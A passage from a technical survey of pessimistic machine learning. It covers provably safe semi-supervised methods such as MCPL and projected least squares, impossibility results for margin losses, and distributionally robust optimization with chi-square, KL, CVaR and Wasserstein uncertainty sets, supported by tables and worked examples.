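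The likelihood rose on the training set in all 16,000 runs, as the theorem predicts, and on the test data in all but two. MCPL closed at least 91% of the gap in average test likelihood between the supervised model and one trained with every label. It closed a median of only about 17% of the gap in test error.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Supervised test error | MCPL | Constrained LDA | All labels known |
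|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical digits | 132 | 16.1% | 11.3% | 90.0% | 4.9% |
| Shuttle | 19 | 13.4% | 10.3% | 82.2% | 5.9% |
| Landsat | 72 | 29.1% | 25.1% | 30.8% | 16.1% |
| Letter | 58 | 61.8% | 59.9% | 62.5% | 29.9% |
| Qsar | 78 | 25.7% | 24.7% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Spectf heart | 88 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 29.3% | 26.0% |

MCPL's average test error was lower than the supervised model's on every dataset except Spectf, where the two were equal. On the training inputs, MCPL's error was higher than the supervised model's on Spectf (21.0% against 20.3%) and on a dataset of spectrometer readings (50.1% against 47.5%), even though its likelihood was higher on both. A lower average error also doesn't guarantee an improvement for someone with a single dataset. On a set of climate simulations, MCPL had a lower test error than the supervised model in only 64% of the runs.

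Constrained LDA is Loog's earlier method, which adjusts the model to agree with the mean and covariance of all the inputs. It had a lower test error than MCPL on seven of the 16 datasets but failed badly on two. Loog left self-training out of these tests, citing earlier experiments in which constrained LDA had done much better than self-training and EM.

The supervised baseline was also weak. LDA has to estimate a covariance matrix, and an estimate from about two examples per feature is unstable. Loog credits the very large likelihood gains to the unlabelled inputs stabilizing this estimate. Ordinary regularization would probably have given some of the same benefit without unlabelled data.

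### Least squares against self-training

Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Projected Estimators for Robust Semi-supervised Classification*, prove a similar guarantee for the least-squares classifier, which fits a linear score to the labels by minimizing squared error. They consider every classifier that least squares could produce from some choice of the missing labels, including fractional labels. This set is convex and contains the classifier for the true labels. Their method moves the supervised classifier to the nearest point in the set, measuring distance by the difference in scores over all the training inputs. Projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any member of the set, so the new classifier is at least as close to the one with the true labels. The squared distance to that classifier equals the excess squared loss, so the loss on the full training set can't rise.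 The method is equivalent to the contrastive pessimistic rule with squared loss in place of likelihood.

A less cautious version, implicitly constrained least squares (ICLS), uses the same set but picks the member with the lowest loss on the labelled examples. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) proves that ICLS never does worse, but only for a limited one-dimensional setting.

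Krijthe and Loog compared both with self-training on 16 two-class datasets, using five more labelled examples than there were features. They also tested the transductive SVM, which looks for a boundary through regions with few inputs. The last column gives the number of datasets on which each method was significantly better than, level with or worse than its supervised version.

| Method | Average error over 16 datasets | Better / level / worse |
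|---|---|---|
| Supervised least squares | 35% | |
| Self-trained least squares | 31% | 9 / 5 / 2 |
| Projection (proved safe) | 33% | 10 / 6 / 0 |
| ICLS | 26% | 13 / 3 / 0 |
| Supervised SVM | 22% | |
| Transductive SVM | 22% | 5 / 8 / 3 |

The projection method was never significantly worse than the supervised classifier, but it had the smallest average gain of the three least-squares methods. ICLS, which has almost no supporting theory, did much better and was also never significantly worse. A supervised SVM, which is regularized and uses no unlabelled data, had a lower average error than all of them. On the Digit1 dataset, its error was 6%, compared with 42% for supervised least squares and 38% for the projection method. Unregularized least squares is very unstable when there are barely more examples than features, so much of the gain from unlabelled data came from correcting the baseline's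 instability.

Krijthe and Loog also found that loss and error can move in opposite directions. As they added unlabelled inputs from Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, the self-trained classifier's squared loss on test data kept falling, but its error rate began to rise.

### Why logistic regression and SVMs can't have this guarantee

LDA and least squares are unusual in allowing this guarantee. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) proves that no semi-supervised method can offer it for a large class of linear classifiers, including logistic regression and SVMs.

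Each label y is +1 or −1, and a classifier with weights w gives an input x the score s = x·w. A margin loss φ(ys) depends only on the label times the score. The log loss and the hinge loss are convex margin losses that never increase as ys grows. Krijthe and Loog call a semi-supervised classifier safe if its total loss on the labelled and unlabelled training inputs is no higher than the supervised classifier's for every possible labelling of the unlabelled inputs. They ask whether a safe classifier can have a lower loss than the supervised one for at least one labelling.

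Suppose a method changes the supervised weights. If the change raises an unlabelled input's score, the loss on that input can't fall when its label is −1. If it lowers the score, the loss can't fall when the label is +1. The adversary can therefore label every unlabelled input so that its loss doesn't fall. The loss on the labelled examples rises, because only the supervised weights minimize it. The total loss is then higher under this labelling, which might be the true one, so the only safe method is to keep the supervised classifier.

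The result also holds with soft labels. Here the adversary can choose labels for which the supervised classifier is already the best fit:

q = φ′(−s) / (φ′(s) + φ′(−s)),

where φ′ is the slope of the loss and q is the probability of the label +1. For logistic regression, this is the probability that the classifier itself predicts. If you label the new inputs with the classifier's own probabilities and retrain, you get the same classifier back.

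For the squared loss (1 − ys)², the formula gives q = (s + 1)/2, which isn't a valid probability when s is above 1 or below −1. An input with a score of 1.5 would need a probability of 1.25. Lowering that score to 1 reduces the loss whatever the label is, from 0.25 to 0 if it is +1 and from 6.25 to 4 if it is −1. A small enough step is safe because the labelled loss is flat at its minimum and barely rises. With several unlabelled inputs the effects can cancel, but if there are at least as many inputs as features, an average squared score above 1 ensures a gain. The absolute loss |1 − ys| sometimes allows safe gains for the same reason.

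This kind of gain may not improve any decisions. In the example, the classifier predicts +1 before and after the change. Krijthe and Loog concede that the improvements may come where squared loss approximates the error rate poorly. No such guarantee is possible for the error rate on the unlabelled inputs, because any prediction that a method changes might have been right.

For logistic regression, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible labelling of a particular dataset. Semi-supervised methods can still help on average, in large samples, or when an assumption about the data is true. For example, Li and Zhou proved that their safe semi-supervised SVM is never less accurate than the supervised one if the true labelling matches one of the boundaries their algorithm finds in regions with few inputs. Sokolovska and colleagues proved that a semi-supervised form of logistic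 regression has at most the supervised version's variance in the limit of large samples.

### Sum-product networks

*Safe Semi-Supervised Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (Trapp, Madl and colleagues, 2017) applies Loog's rule to a more flexible model. A sum-product network builds a complicated distribution from simple ones by repeatedly multiplying and averaging them, which keeps exact probabilities quick to compute. The algorithm alternates between improving the network for the current soft labels and changing those labels to reduce the network's gain over the supervised network.

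One version maximizes the joint likelihood of inputs and labels, as Loog did. Its test likelihood was higher than the supervised network's on six of nine datasets, equal on Wine, and slightly lower on Parkinsons and WDBC, a breast cancer dataset.

The other version maximizes only the probability of the labels given the inputs, and the impossibility argument applies to it again. The argument doesn't require a linear model or exactly two labels. If a classifier outputs probabilities, changing its prediction for an input must lower the probability of at least one label, and the adversary can choose that label. So if the supervised network already fits the labelled examples as well as any network in its family can, any change to its predictions on the unlabelled inputs could make it do worse.

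Trapp and colleagues nevertheless found that this version beat the supervised network on eight of ten datasets. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 on Wine, but fell from 0.41 to 0.40 on BUPA, a set of liver tests, and from 0.07 to 0.03 on Fertility. The guarantee can't explain the gains if the supervised networks were fully optimized. The gains more likely come from the search, which started from the supervised network's guesses. Other semi-supervised methods scored higher on six of the ten datasets.

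### Weaker guarantees for deep networks

The same argument covers deep classifiers trained with log loss, so recent work has settled for weaker promises. Schmutz and colleagues call a method safe if its theoretical guarantees are at least as strong as those of training on the labelled data alone. Typical deep methods add a term H to the training loss that needs no labels, such as the loss on a pseudo-label. This makes the training loss a biased estimate of the true one. Their correction subtracts the same term on the labelled inputs:

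average labelled loss + λ · (average H on unlabelled inputs − average H on labelled inputs).

If the labelled inputs are chosen at random, the two averages of H are equal in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight λ. With the best λ, its variance is 1 − (n_u/n)ρ² times that of the labelled loss alone, where n_u/n is the share of inputs without labels and ρ is the correlation between H and the true loss. If 90% of inputs have no label and ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by 22.5%. But too large a λ increases the variance, and Schmutz and colleagues couldn't estimate the best value well from few labels.

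| Test | Labelled examples | Labelled data only | Pseudo-label method | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST, average accuracy over classes | 1,000 | 26.9% | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 4,000 | 87.3% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 10,000 | 62.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy on worst class | 10,000 | 28% | 23% | 31% |

On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one class is much more common than the rest, training with pseudo-labels gave a worse network than ignoring the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100, pseudo-labels raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst class, although this result comes from a single split of the data. The pseudo-label method in the CIFAR tests was a modified form of FixMatch, a popular method. The original FixMatch, which has no such guarantee, scored 95.5% and 71.9%, so the correction did not improve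 on the best existing accuracy.

*SADA* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction to combine guesses of unknown quality from several outside models, such as large language models. Each set of guesses gets its own weight, and setting all the weights to zero recovers the labelled-only estimate, just as Loog's options include θ_sup. When the aim is to estimate a quantity such as an average outcome, the variance in the limit of large samples is no higher than with labelled data alone, however bad the guesses are. For prediction, the guarantee is only that the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as with labelled data alone. Neither guarantee covers a particular small dataset, the case Loog's rule addressed.

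In deep learning, "safe" also has another meaning. *Safe Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning Using In-Distribution Data as Positive Examples* (2024) uses it for methods that handle unlabelled images from classes absent from the labelled data, usually by removing those images or giving them less weight. These methods address one common cause of harm, but they don't guarantee that the learner will do at least as well as the supervised baseline.

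That baseline has since become much harder to beat. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) starts from large pre-trained vision networks and tunes every method with equal care. Across 12 settings, fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class matched or beat semi-supervised methods that also used a large set of unlabelled images.

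## What do distributionally robust methods promise?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) limits the adversary by distance, whereas the adversaries in earlier sections could choose labels or had to keep feature averages close to the observed ones. The uncertainty set is a ball containing every distribution within a chosen radius of the training sample, and the learner minimizes its worst-case risk over that ball.

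The measure of distance determines what the adversary can do. Some distances let it change only how much each training example counts, while others let it move the examples and so create inputs that nobody has recorded. In both cases there are common conditions under which the game reduces to ordinary training plus a penalty. (Sets built from known groups of examples have a section of their own.)

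### Reweighting the examples

ERM gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n. An adversary who reweights the sample changes these to p_1, ..., p_n, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. An f-divergence measures how far the new weights are from equal ones, by averaging f(n·p_i) over the examples for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The function f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the chi-square ball

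(1/2n) Σ (n·p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ/n,

where ρ sets the size. The delivery firm's interval from 0.6 to 0.8 was already a ball of this kind, with ρ at about 2.4.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. It is also a reweighting, in which the adversary can give each of the n examples a weight of up to 1/(αn). With ten examples and α = 20%, the cap is one half, so the adversary puts half the weight on each of the two largest losses.

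Suppose a predictor's ten training losses are eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 2.0.

| Uncertainty set | Weight on each loss of 0.1 | Weight on 1.0 | Weight on 2.0 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample alone (ERM) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.38 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 1/n | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.220 | 0.65 |
| KL ball, radius 1/n | 0.078 | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
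| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The chi-square adversary shifts weight gradually as ρ grows. The eight easy examples keep some weight until ρ reaches about 23, and at ρ = 45 the adversary can put all the weight on the example with the largest loss.

The learner has to minimize this worst case over predictors. Duchi and Namkoong do so by finding the worst weights for the current predictor, which takes little more time than sorting the losses. They then take a gradient step on the weighted average loss, and repeat. The alternative is to put a price on each constraint, as in the derivation of the adversarial surrogate loss. Let λ be the price of divergence and η the price of the rule that the weights add up to 1. The adversary can then choose each example's weight separately, and for a radius r the worst case becomes

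minimize over λ > 0 and η: λr + η + (λ/n) Σ f\*((loss_i − η)/λ),

where f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, use a more general version of this dual. Working out f\* gives a simple formula in each case:

- CVaR: minimize over η: η + (1/αn) Σ max(loss_i − η, 0)
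- Chi-square: minimize over η: η + √(1 + 2r) · √((1/n) Σ max(loss_i − η, 0)²)
- KL: minimize over λ > 0: λr + λ log((1/n) Σ exp(loss_i/λ))

For the ten losses with α = 20%, setting η to 0.5 leaves excesses of 0.5 and 1.5. These add up to 2, so the formula gives 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.5. Any η between 0.1 and 1.0 gives the same answer. Each formula is a minimization, so the learner can adjust η or λ and the model together by gradient descent. The problem remains convex if the original loss was convex.

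However, reweighting the recorded examples cannot add new ones. Under the chi-square and KL divergences, any distribution that gives probability to an unrecorded input is infinitely far from the sample. So when inputs vary continuously, the ball never contains the true distribution, whatever the radius.

### Moving the examples

The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another when moving a probability m over a distance d costs m·d. An adversary with radius ε can move every example by ε, or a tenth of them by 10ε. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the dual, in which γ is the price of moving a unit of probability one unit of distance:

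minimize over γ ≥ 0: γε + (1/n) Σ_i max over z of [loss(z) − γ‖z − z_i‖].

At a given price, the adversary moves an example only if the loss rises by more than the move costs.

The maximum over z is hard to compute because it ranges over every possible example. When the loss is a maximum of a few concave functions, Kuhn and colleagues turn the problem into a finite convex program. For most other losses, including those of neural networks, nobody can compute the maximum exactly. In *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) replace it with a smooth average over random perturbations of each example, giving the most harmful perturbations the most weight. This makes gradient methods possible, but it can take a lot of computation. In one of their problems, on a graph with 350 edges, 100 training examples with ten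 perturbations each would require about 122 million random numbers per step, so they use small batches.

Birrell and Shen combine the two kinds of adversary into one that first moves the examples and then reweights them. The dual is the reweighting formula with each example's loss replaced by its loss after the move.

### A small chi-square ball penalizes variance

The chi-square worst case has a simple form when the ball is small. Write each weight as p_i = 1/n + u_i, where the changes u_i add up to zero. The weighted average loss is then

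mean + Σ u_i (loss_i − mean),

and the ball requires Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when each u_i is proportional to loss_i − mean. If s² is the variance of the losses, this gives

worst case = mean + √(2ρs²/n).

The ten losses have a variance of 0.3636, so for ρ = 1 the worst case is 0.38 + √(2 × 0.3636/10) = 0.65, as in the table. The formula is exact as long as it requires no negative weights. Otherwise the true worst case is lower, but Duchi and Namkoong prove that the difference is at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the range of the losses.

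Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil had already proposed penalizing the variance directly, since a low average loss is more trustworthy when the losses vary little. But a variance penalty usually makes the problem non-convex, whereas the robust version stays convex. It can also reward a model for increasing a small loss, because this brings the losses closer together. The robust version can't do this because it gives no example a negative weight. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), a companion paper that derives a similar expansion for other f-divergences, describes this as penalizing only the downside.

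Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the penalty helps a great deal. The learner chooses a number θ, each observation x is occasionally 0 and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is |θ − x| − |x|. Choosing θ = 0 always gives a loss of zero. ERM picks the sample median, which is 1 or −1 whenever either value has a majority. If a zero occurs with probability 1/√n, then in roughly a third of large samples ERM's expected loss is 1/√n above the best possible. With high probability, the robust learner's expected loss is at most 45 log n/n above the best possible. Duchi and Namkoong admit the example is contrived, and their bound falls below 1/√n only with more than 300,000 observations.

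They also calculate how much harm the penalty does when ERM already works well. In smooth problems with large samples, it adds a bias that raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to ρ/n. The bias disappears if small changes to the model leave the variance of the loss unchanged, as in linear regression with Gaussian noise and the right features.

### A Wasserstein ball penalizes large weights

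Take a linear classifier with hinge loss, and let the adversary move inputs but not change labels. Moving an input by a distance d changes its score θ·x by at most ‖θ‖d, so the loss rises by at most that much. If the price γ is at least ‖θ‖, no move is worthwhile. If γ is any lower, the adversary can gain without limit by moving an example ever further in the harmful direction. The best price is therefore exactly ‖θ‖, and

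worst case = average loss + ε‖θ‖.

This is the objective of a support vector machine, except that the standard version squares the length of θ. Both versions give the same range of classifiers as the strength of the penalty varies. Log loss gives the same penalty because its steepest slope is also 1. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general result for any convex loss and unbounded inputs, where the steepest slope of the loss replaces ‖θ‖.

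The penalty depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the ten losses are hinge losses, the classifier's weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the radius is 0.2. With straight-line distance, the penalty uses the length of the weight vector, which is 1, and the worst case is 0.38 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.58. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.4, and the worst case is 0.38 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.66. The lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to zero, uses this second penalty, so a lasso user is guarding against a small change in every feature at once.

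Squared error needs a different ball, because its slope has no limit and the worst case above would be infinite. If the cost of a move is its squared distance, and the average cost can be at most ε², then solving the dual gives

√(worst-case squared error) = √(average squared error) + ε‖θ‖.

For all these models, Wasserstein DRO makes exactly the same predictions as ERM with a familiar regularizer. It adds only a reason for the penalty and a way to set its strength. Farnia and Tse had reached a similar conclusion about slack in moment constraints.

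The derivation also shows how implausible the adversary's choice can be. Kuhn and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their theorem, no distribution in the ball attains the worst case. The adversary approaches it by moving an ever smaller fraction of one example ever further away. Real inputs often have limits, and then the penalty is too pessimistic. In one of their examples, the only observation is 0, the loss is max(0, x − 1), and the radius ε is below 2. The worst case is ε if x can be any number, but only ε/2 if x can't exceed 2.

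Jin, Wise and Paschalidis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis*, apply the idea to Cox regression, which predicts the time until a patient has some event. Their adversary can change both a patient's features and the recorded time, which again gives a penalty on the norm of the weights. They report predictions over 5% more accurate than those of two earlier Cox models. But they also had to modify the Cox loss, in which each patient's loss depends on the other patients, so the gain may not come from pessimism alone.

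### When training gives a bound on future loss

Kuhn and colleagues motivate DRO with what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The average loss of a fixed predictor on a sample is an unbiased estimate of its future loss, but when we choose the predictor with the lowest average loss among many, that average tends to underestimate its future loss. If 100 classifiers guess independently at random on 100 examples with two equally common labels, the lowest error rate will average about 37%, although every classifier will be wrong about half the time on new examples.

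A ball that contains the true distribution solves this problem. The minimum found in training is then a certificate, an upper limit on the expected loss, as with minimax risk classifiers. Villuendas and colleagues saw this pattern on two network problems, including one about assigning traffic to roads. ERM's loss on new data was higher than its training value, while the robust solutions' losses were lower than theirs.

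The radius a Wasserstein ball needs to contain the true distribution grows quickly with dimension. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that no set of n points can get closer to a typical distribution in d dimensions than a constant times n^(−1/d). The sample itself is close to the best such set, so cleverer estimation won't help. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guarantee proved in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) uses a radius proportional to n^(−1/max(2, d)). Halving that radius takes four times as many examples in one or two dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten, and about 10²³⁶ times as many in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, one for each pixel.

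Covering the whole distribution is more than a learner needs, and later work exploits this. For a linear model, the penalized loss only has to be at least as high as the true loss for every θ. The sampling error in a linear model's average loss shrinks like 1/√n, and Li and colleagues credit *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) with showing that a radius of that order is enough for linear models. They also describe work by Blanchet and colleagues in which the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same best parameters as the true one. That again allows a radius of order 1/√n, though the resulting confidence statements hold only in the limit of large samples. (The moment constraints behind the earlier certificates avoid the problem because they concern only a list of averages.)

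Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, change the set itself. Apart from a limit on how spread out the data can be, their set contains every distribution P for which

E_P[loss of z] ≤ average loss of z on the sample + ε, for every allowed decision z.

The true distribution belongs to this set if no decision's average loss on the sample is more than ε below its true expected loss. Apart from logarithmic factors, this requires a radius of about 1/√n in any dimension. The approach also works for dependent, incomplete or partly corrupted data, provided the error in each decision's estimated loss has a suitable bound.

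But this set is only mildly pessimistic, because by definition no decision's worst case is more than ε above its sample average. If the set includes the sample itself, the robust choice's average loss on the sample is therefore within ε of ERM's. If every decision's worst case were exactly ε above its sample average, the robust choice would be the same as ERM's, because adding the same constant to every decision's loss doesn't change which loss is lowest.

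Chi-square balls need a different argument because they never contain the true distribution when it is continuous. Duchi and Namkoong rely on the variance penalty being about as large as the sampling error in the average loss. For a linear model with d features and losses between 0 and M, they prove that the true loss is at most the robust training value plus roughly 11Mρ/(3n). The bound holds with high probability once ρ is large enough compared with d log n. For a fixed ρ, this added term shrinks like 1/n, but it exceeds the largest possible loss once ρ is more than about 3n/11.

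Birrell and Shen prove theorems for a radius that stays fixed as the data grow. They compare the lowest worst-case expected loss over a ball around the sample with the lowest over a ball around the true distribution. For n examples and losses between 0 and β, the chance that one exceeds the other by more than 2D_n + t is at most exp(−2nt²/β²), where D_n measures how flexible the model is and normally shrinks as n grows. With losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, a gap of more than 2D_n + 0.02 has a probability below 0.04%. They also prove that the solution found on the sample is nearly optimal for the ball around the true distribution. That ball has the true distribution at its centre, so the result limits the true loss even if the sample ball doesn't contain the true distribution.

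### A radius for shift

If the radius only has to cover sampling error, it should shrink to zero as data accumulate. A learner who expects future data to come from a different distribution needs a radius that stays fixed. Li and colleagues compare the two methods in this situation. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between source and target, and L a limit on the slope of the loss. Their bounds on excess loss in the target are

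ERM: L·D + sampling terms

DRO with radius r: L·(distance from the ball to the target) + a penalty that grows with r + sampling terms.

If D is 0.3 and r is 0.2, the target is 0.1 from the edge of the ball, so the shift term falls by two thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty. Earlier bounds covered either data with no shift or the worst case over the whole ball, and they only got worse as r grew, so they gave no reason to choose a larger ball. If the inputs stay within a bounded region, the sampling error in the new bounds shrinks like 1/√n, without the dependence on dimension.

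Li and colleagues also construct an example in which ERM's loss grows in proportion to D. But a smaller upper bound on DRO's loss doesn't prove that DRO does better on a given shift. DRO suits a user who knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, the bounds can favour robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable level of loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the distribution shifts further.

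### Experiments with the chi-square ball

One of Duchi and Namkoong's three experiments was a simulation with 50 parameters and samples of 100 to 10,000, repeated 1,200 times per setting. They set ρ by a formula meant to make the bound hold at least 95% of the time, and the bound held in every run. The robust method beat ERM in every setting. With 100 examples and medium noise, its average excess loss was 0.0076, compared with 0.042 for ERM. But they had designed the problem so that the loss at the best parameters had zero variance, which is the ideal case for a variance penalty.

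The other two used real data. The HIV-1 protease task is to predict whether an enzyme from the virus will cut a given protein fragment. The dataset has 6,590 examples, 50,960 features and about one positive for every four negatives. Duchi and Namkoong trained on nine tenths of the data in each of 50 random splits, using log loss and a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| ρ | Test log loss, bits | Training error | Test error | Test error, rare class | Test error, common class |
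|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.25 | 5.5% | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 4.5% | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 2.4% | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% |

The test error fell slightly, with nearly all of the improvement on the rare class. Log loss, which the method is meant to keep low, got much worse, and Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why the error rate improved anyway. The gap between training and test error widened from 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points, so overfitting didn't decrease either. Pessimism seems to have helped mainly by giving hard examples more weight.

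The larger values of ρ are also far outside the range the theory covers. With 5,931 training examples, setting ρ = 10,000 lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst 23% of them. The correction term in the guarantee would then be about six times the largest possible loss.

In their final experiment, Duchi and Namkoong sorted 804,414 Reuters news articles into four overlapping categories. They trained on a tenth of the articles and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. For Economics, the rarest category, ERM found 67.6% of the relevant articles, and the robust method with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%. Of the articles labelled Economics, the share that belonged there fell from 89.0% with ERM to 86.6% with the robust method, and to 74.8% when ρ was raised to 1,000,000. The only baseline was ERM with the same limit on the weights. Giving Economics articles extra weight, or lowering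 the score needed to assign the label, might have had a similar effect.

For both real datasets, Duchi and Namkoong report results for a range of ρ but don't test a rule for choosing one. The figures therefore show how well the method could do with a good choice of ρ, but not how well it would do with the ρ a user would choose.

### Choosing the radius

A radius large enough for a guarantee is often too large for accurate predictions, as with the widths of a minimax risk classifier. A user who mainly wants accuracy can choose the radius by cross-validation, which can select ERM if the candidates include zero. With a radius chosen this way, the minimum found in training may no longer be a certificate.

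For a linear model with a Wasserstein ball, the user can recover the certificate as Mazuelas and colleagues did, by certifying with a wider set than the one used in training. With a valid radius, one that covers the sampling error, the bound holds for every θ at once, so it doesn't matter how the user chose θ. Suppose the classifier with weights 0.6 and 0.8 was trained with a cross-validated radius of 0.02, and a valid radius would be 0.2. The training value of 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.40 is not a guaranteed bound, but 0.38 + 0.2 = 0.58 is.

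Ordinary cross-validation can't select the radius for distribution shift, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. It would select a small radius even if the target distribution were far from that source. Like the factor Γ that Sahoo and colleagues use for biased samples, this radius has to come from outside knowledge or labelled target data.

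## When does pessimism provably change nothing or do harm?

In some problems, the pessimistic learner and ERM choose the same predictor whatever the radius. In others, a positive radius makes the predictor slightly worse, or much worse if some labels are wrong. We have already seen a proof that logistic regression can't safely use unlabelled data. The negative theorems below mostly concern DRO. They all depend on assumptions, and where an assumption fails, pessimism may still help.

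### Classifiers scored by their error rate

Take two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 8%, and an adversary who puts all the weight on the worst 20% of the data. The first classifier's mistakes fill a quarter of that 20%, so its worst-case error rate is 25%. The second's fill two fifths of it, so its worst-case error rate is 40%. Both now look worse, but the first is still the better one. (If a classifier's ordinary error rate is 20% or more, its worst case is 100%, so the worst case can't rank such classifiers.)

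Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove the same for every f-divergence ball. Zero-one loss has only two values, so the adversary gains nothing by treating one mistake differently from another. If the weights on the mistakes differ, replacing each with their average leaves the weighted error rate unchanged, and because f is convex it doesn't increase the divergence. The worst case therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate e, and it rises with e until it reaches 100%. For a chi-square ball of radius r, it is

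e + √(2r · e(1 − e)).

With r = 0.5, the error rates of 5% and 8% become 27% and 35%.

In practice, classifiers train on a surrogate such as log loss, and Hu and colleagues prove two further results for that case. The first is that, with an unrestricted predictor and exact knowledge of the training distribution, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. If this solution predicted the less likely label for some input, the adversary would have to be giving that label extra weight. But the predictor's loss would be higher on the other label, so the adversary would do better by moving weight there.

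The second result covers finite data and any differentiable family of two-label classifiers, including deep networks. Any solution that DRO training reaches is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. DRO can therefore change the error rate only by changing the shape of the surrogate. This may explain why Duchi and Namkoong's robust classifiers made fewer errors on the HIV data while their log loss got worse, a result that puzzled the two researchers.

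A steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5. DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight, though by only 0.1 percentage points on one. By their theorem, its worst-case error rate was higher too. On satellite images, for example, the ordinary error rate was 25.2% for ERM and 30.8% for DRO, which corresponds to worst-case error rates of about 73% and 79%.

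The proofs apply only when the adversary can weight each example separately. Suppose the classifier with 5% errors makes all of them in a group that forms a tenth of the data, so it is wrong half the time there. The other classifier is wrong 8% of the time in every group. If the adversary can only raise that group's share to one half, the worst-case error rates are 25% and 8%, so the classifier with fewer ordinary errors has the higher worst-case error rate. Hu and colleagues tested an adversary limited in this way. On a dataset of printed letters, training against changes in the class frequencies cut the worst-case error rate over such changes from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

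In regression, the training loss is usually the loss that matters, so a steeper loss can give real protection. But pessimism about the recorded outcomes does not change which predictor least squares chooses. If an adversary can change the outcomes by a root-mean-square amount t, the most damaging attack increases every error by the same proportion. The worst-case mean squared error is then (s + t)², where s is the ordinary root-mean-square error, so the predictor with the lowest s also has the lowest worst-case error. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (Okuno, 2024) reports no evidence that this kind of pessimism improves on the ordinary method.

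### Large samples with no shift

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that, to a first approximation, a little pessimism can't protect a learner from sampling error in smooth problems with plenty of independent data from one distribution. The theorem compares each method's regret relative to the best available choice. This regret is random because the training sample is random.

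The comparison uses second-order stochastic dominance. A random loss A is at least as good as another, B, in this sense if

E[u(A)] ≤ E[u(B)] for every convex function u that never decreases.

We can interpret u as how much somebody minds a loss. Convexity means that each extra unit of loss matters at least as much as the one before. Anyone who prefers smaller losses and doesn't like risk would therefore like A at least as much as B. Equivalently, B has the same distribution as A plus a nonnegative amount, plus noise that averages zero whatever the sum of the first two.

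With one parameter θ, the proof takes a few lines. Near the best value θ\*, the regret is about c(θ − θ\*)². ERM misses θ\* by roughly Y/√n, where Y follows a bell curve centred on zero. Pessimism of strength λ adds a shift of λK, where K is a constant, so the regret becomes

c(Y/√n + λK)² = cY²/n + cλ²K² + 2cλKY/√n.

The first term is ERM's regret. The second is never negative. The third averages zero for any given value of the first, because Y and −Y are equally likely. Pessimism therefore adds a bias and some noise, as in the definition. These additions become negligible relative to ERM's regret if λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, and much larger than ERM's regret if λ shrinks more slowly. For divergence balls, λ is the square root of the radius, so a chi-square ball of radius ρ/n makes additions of the same order as ERM's regret.

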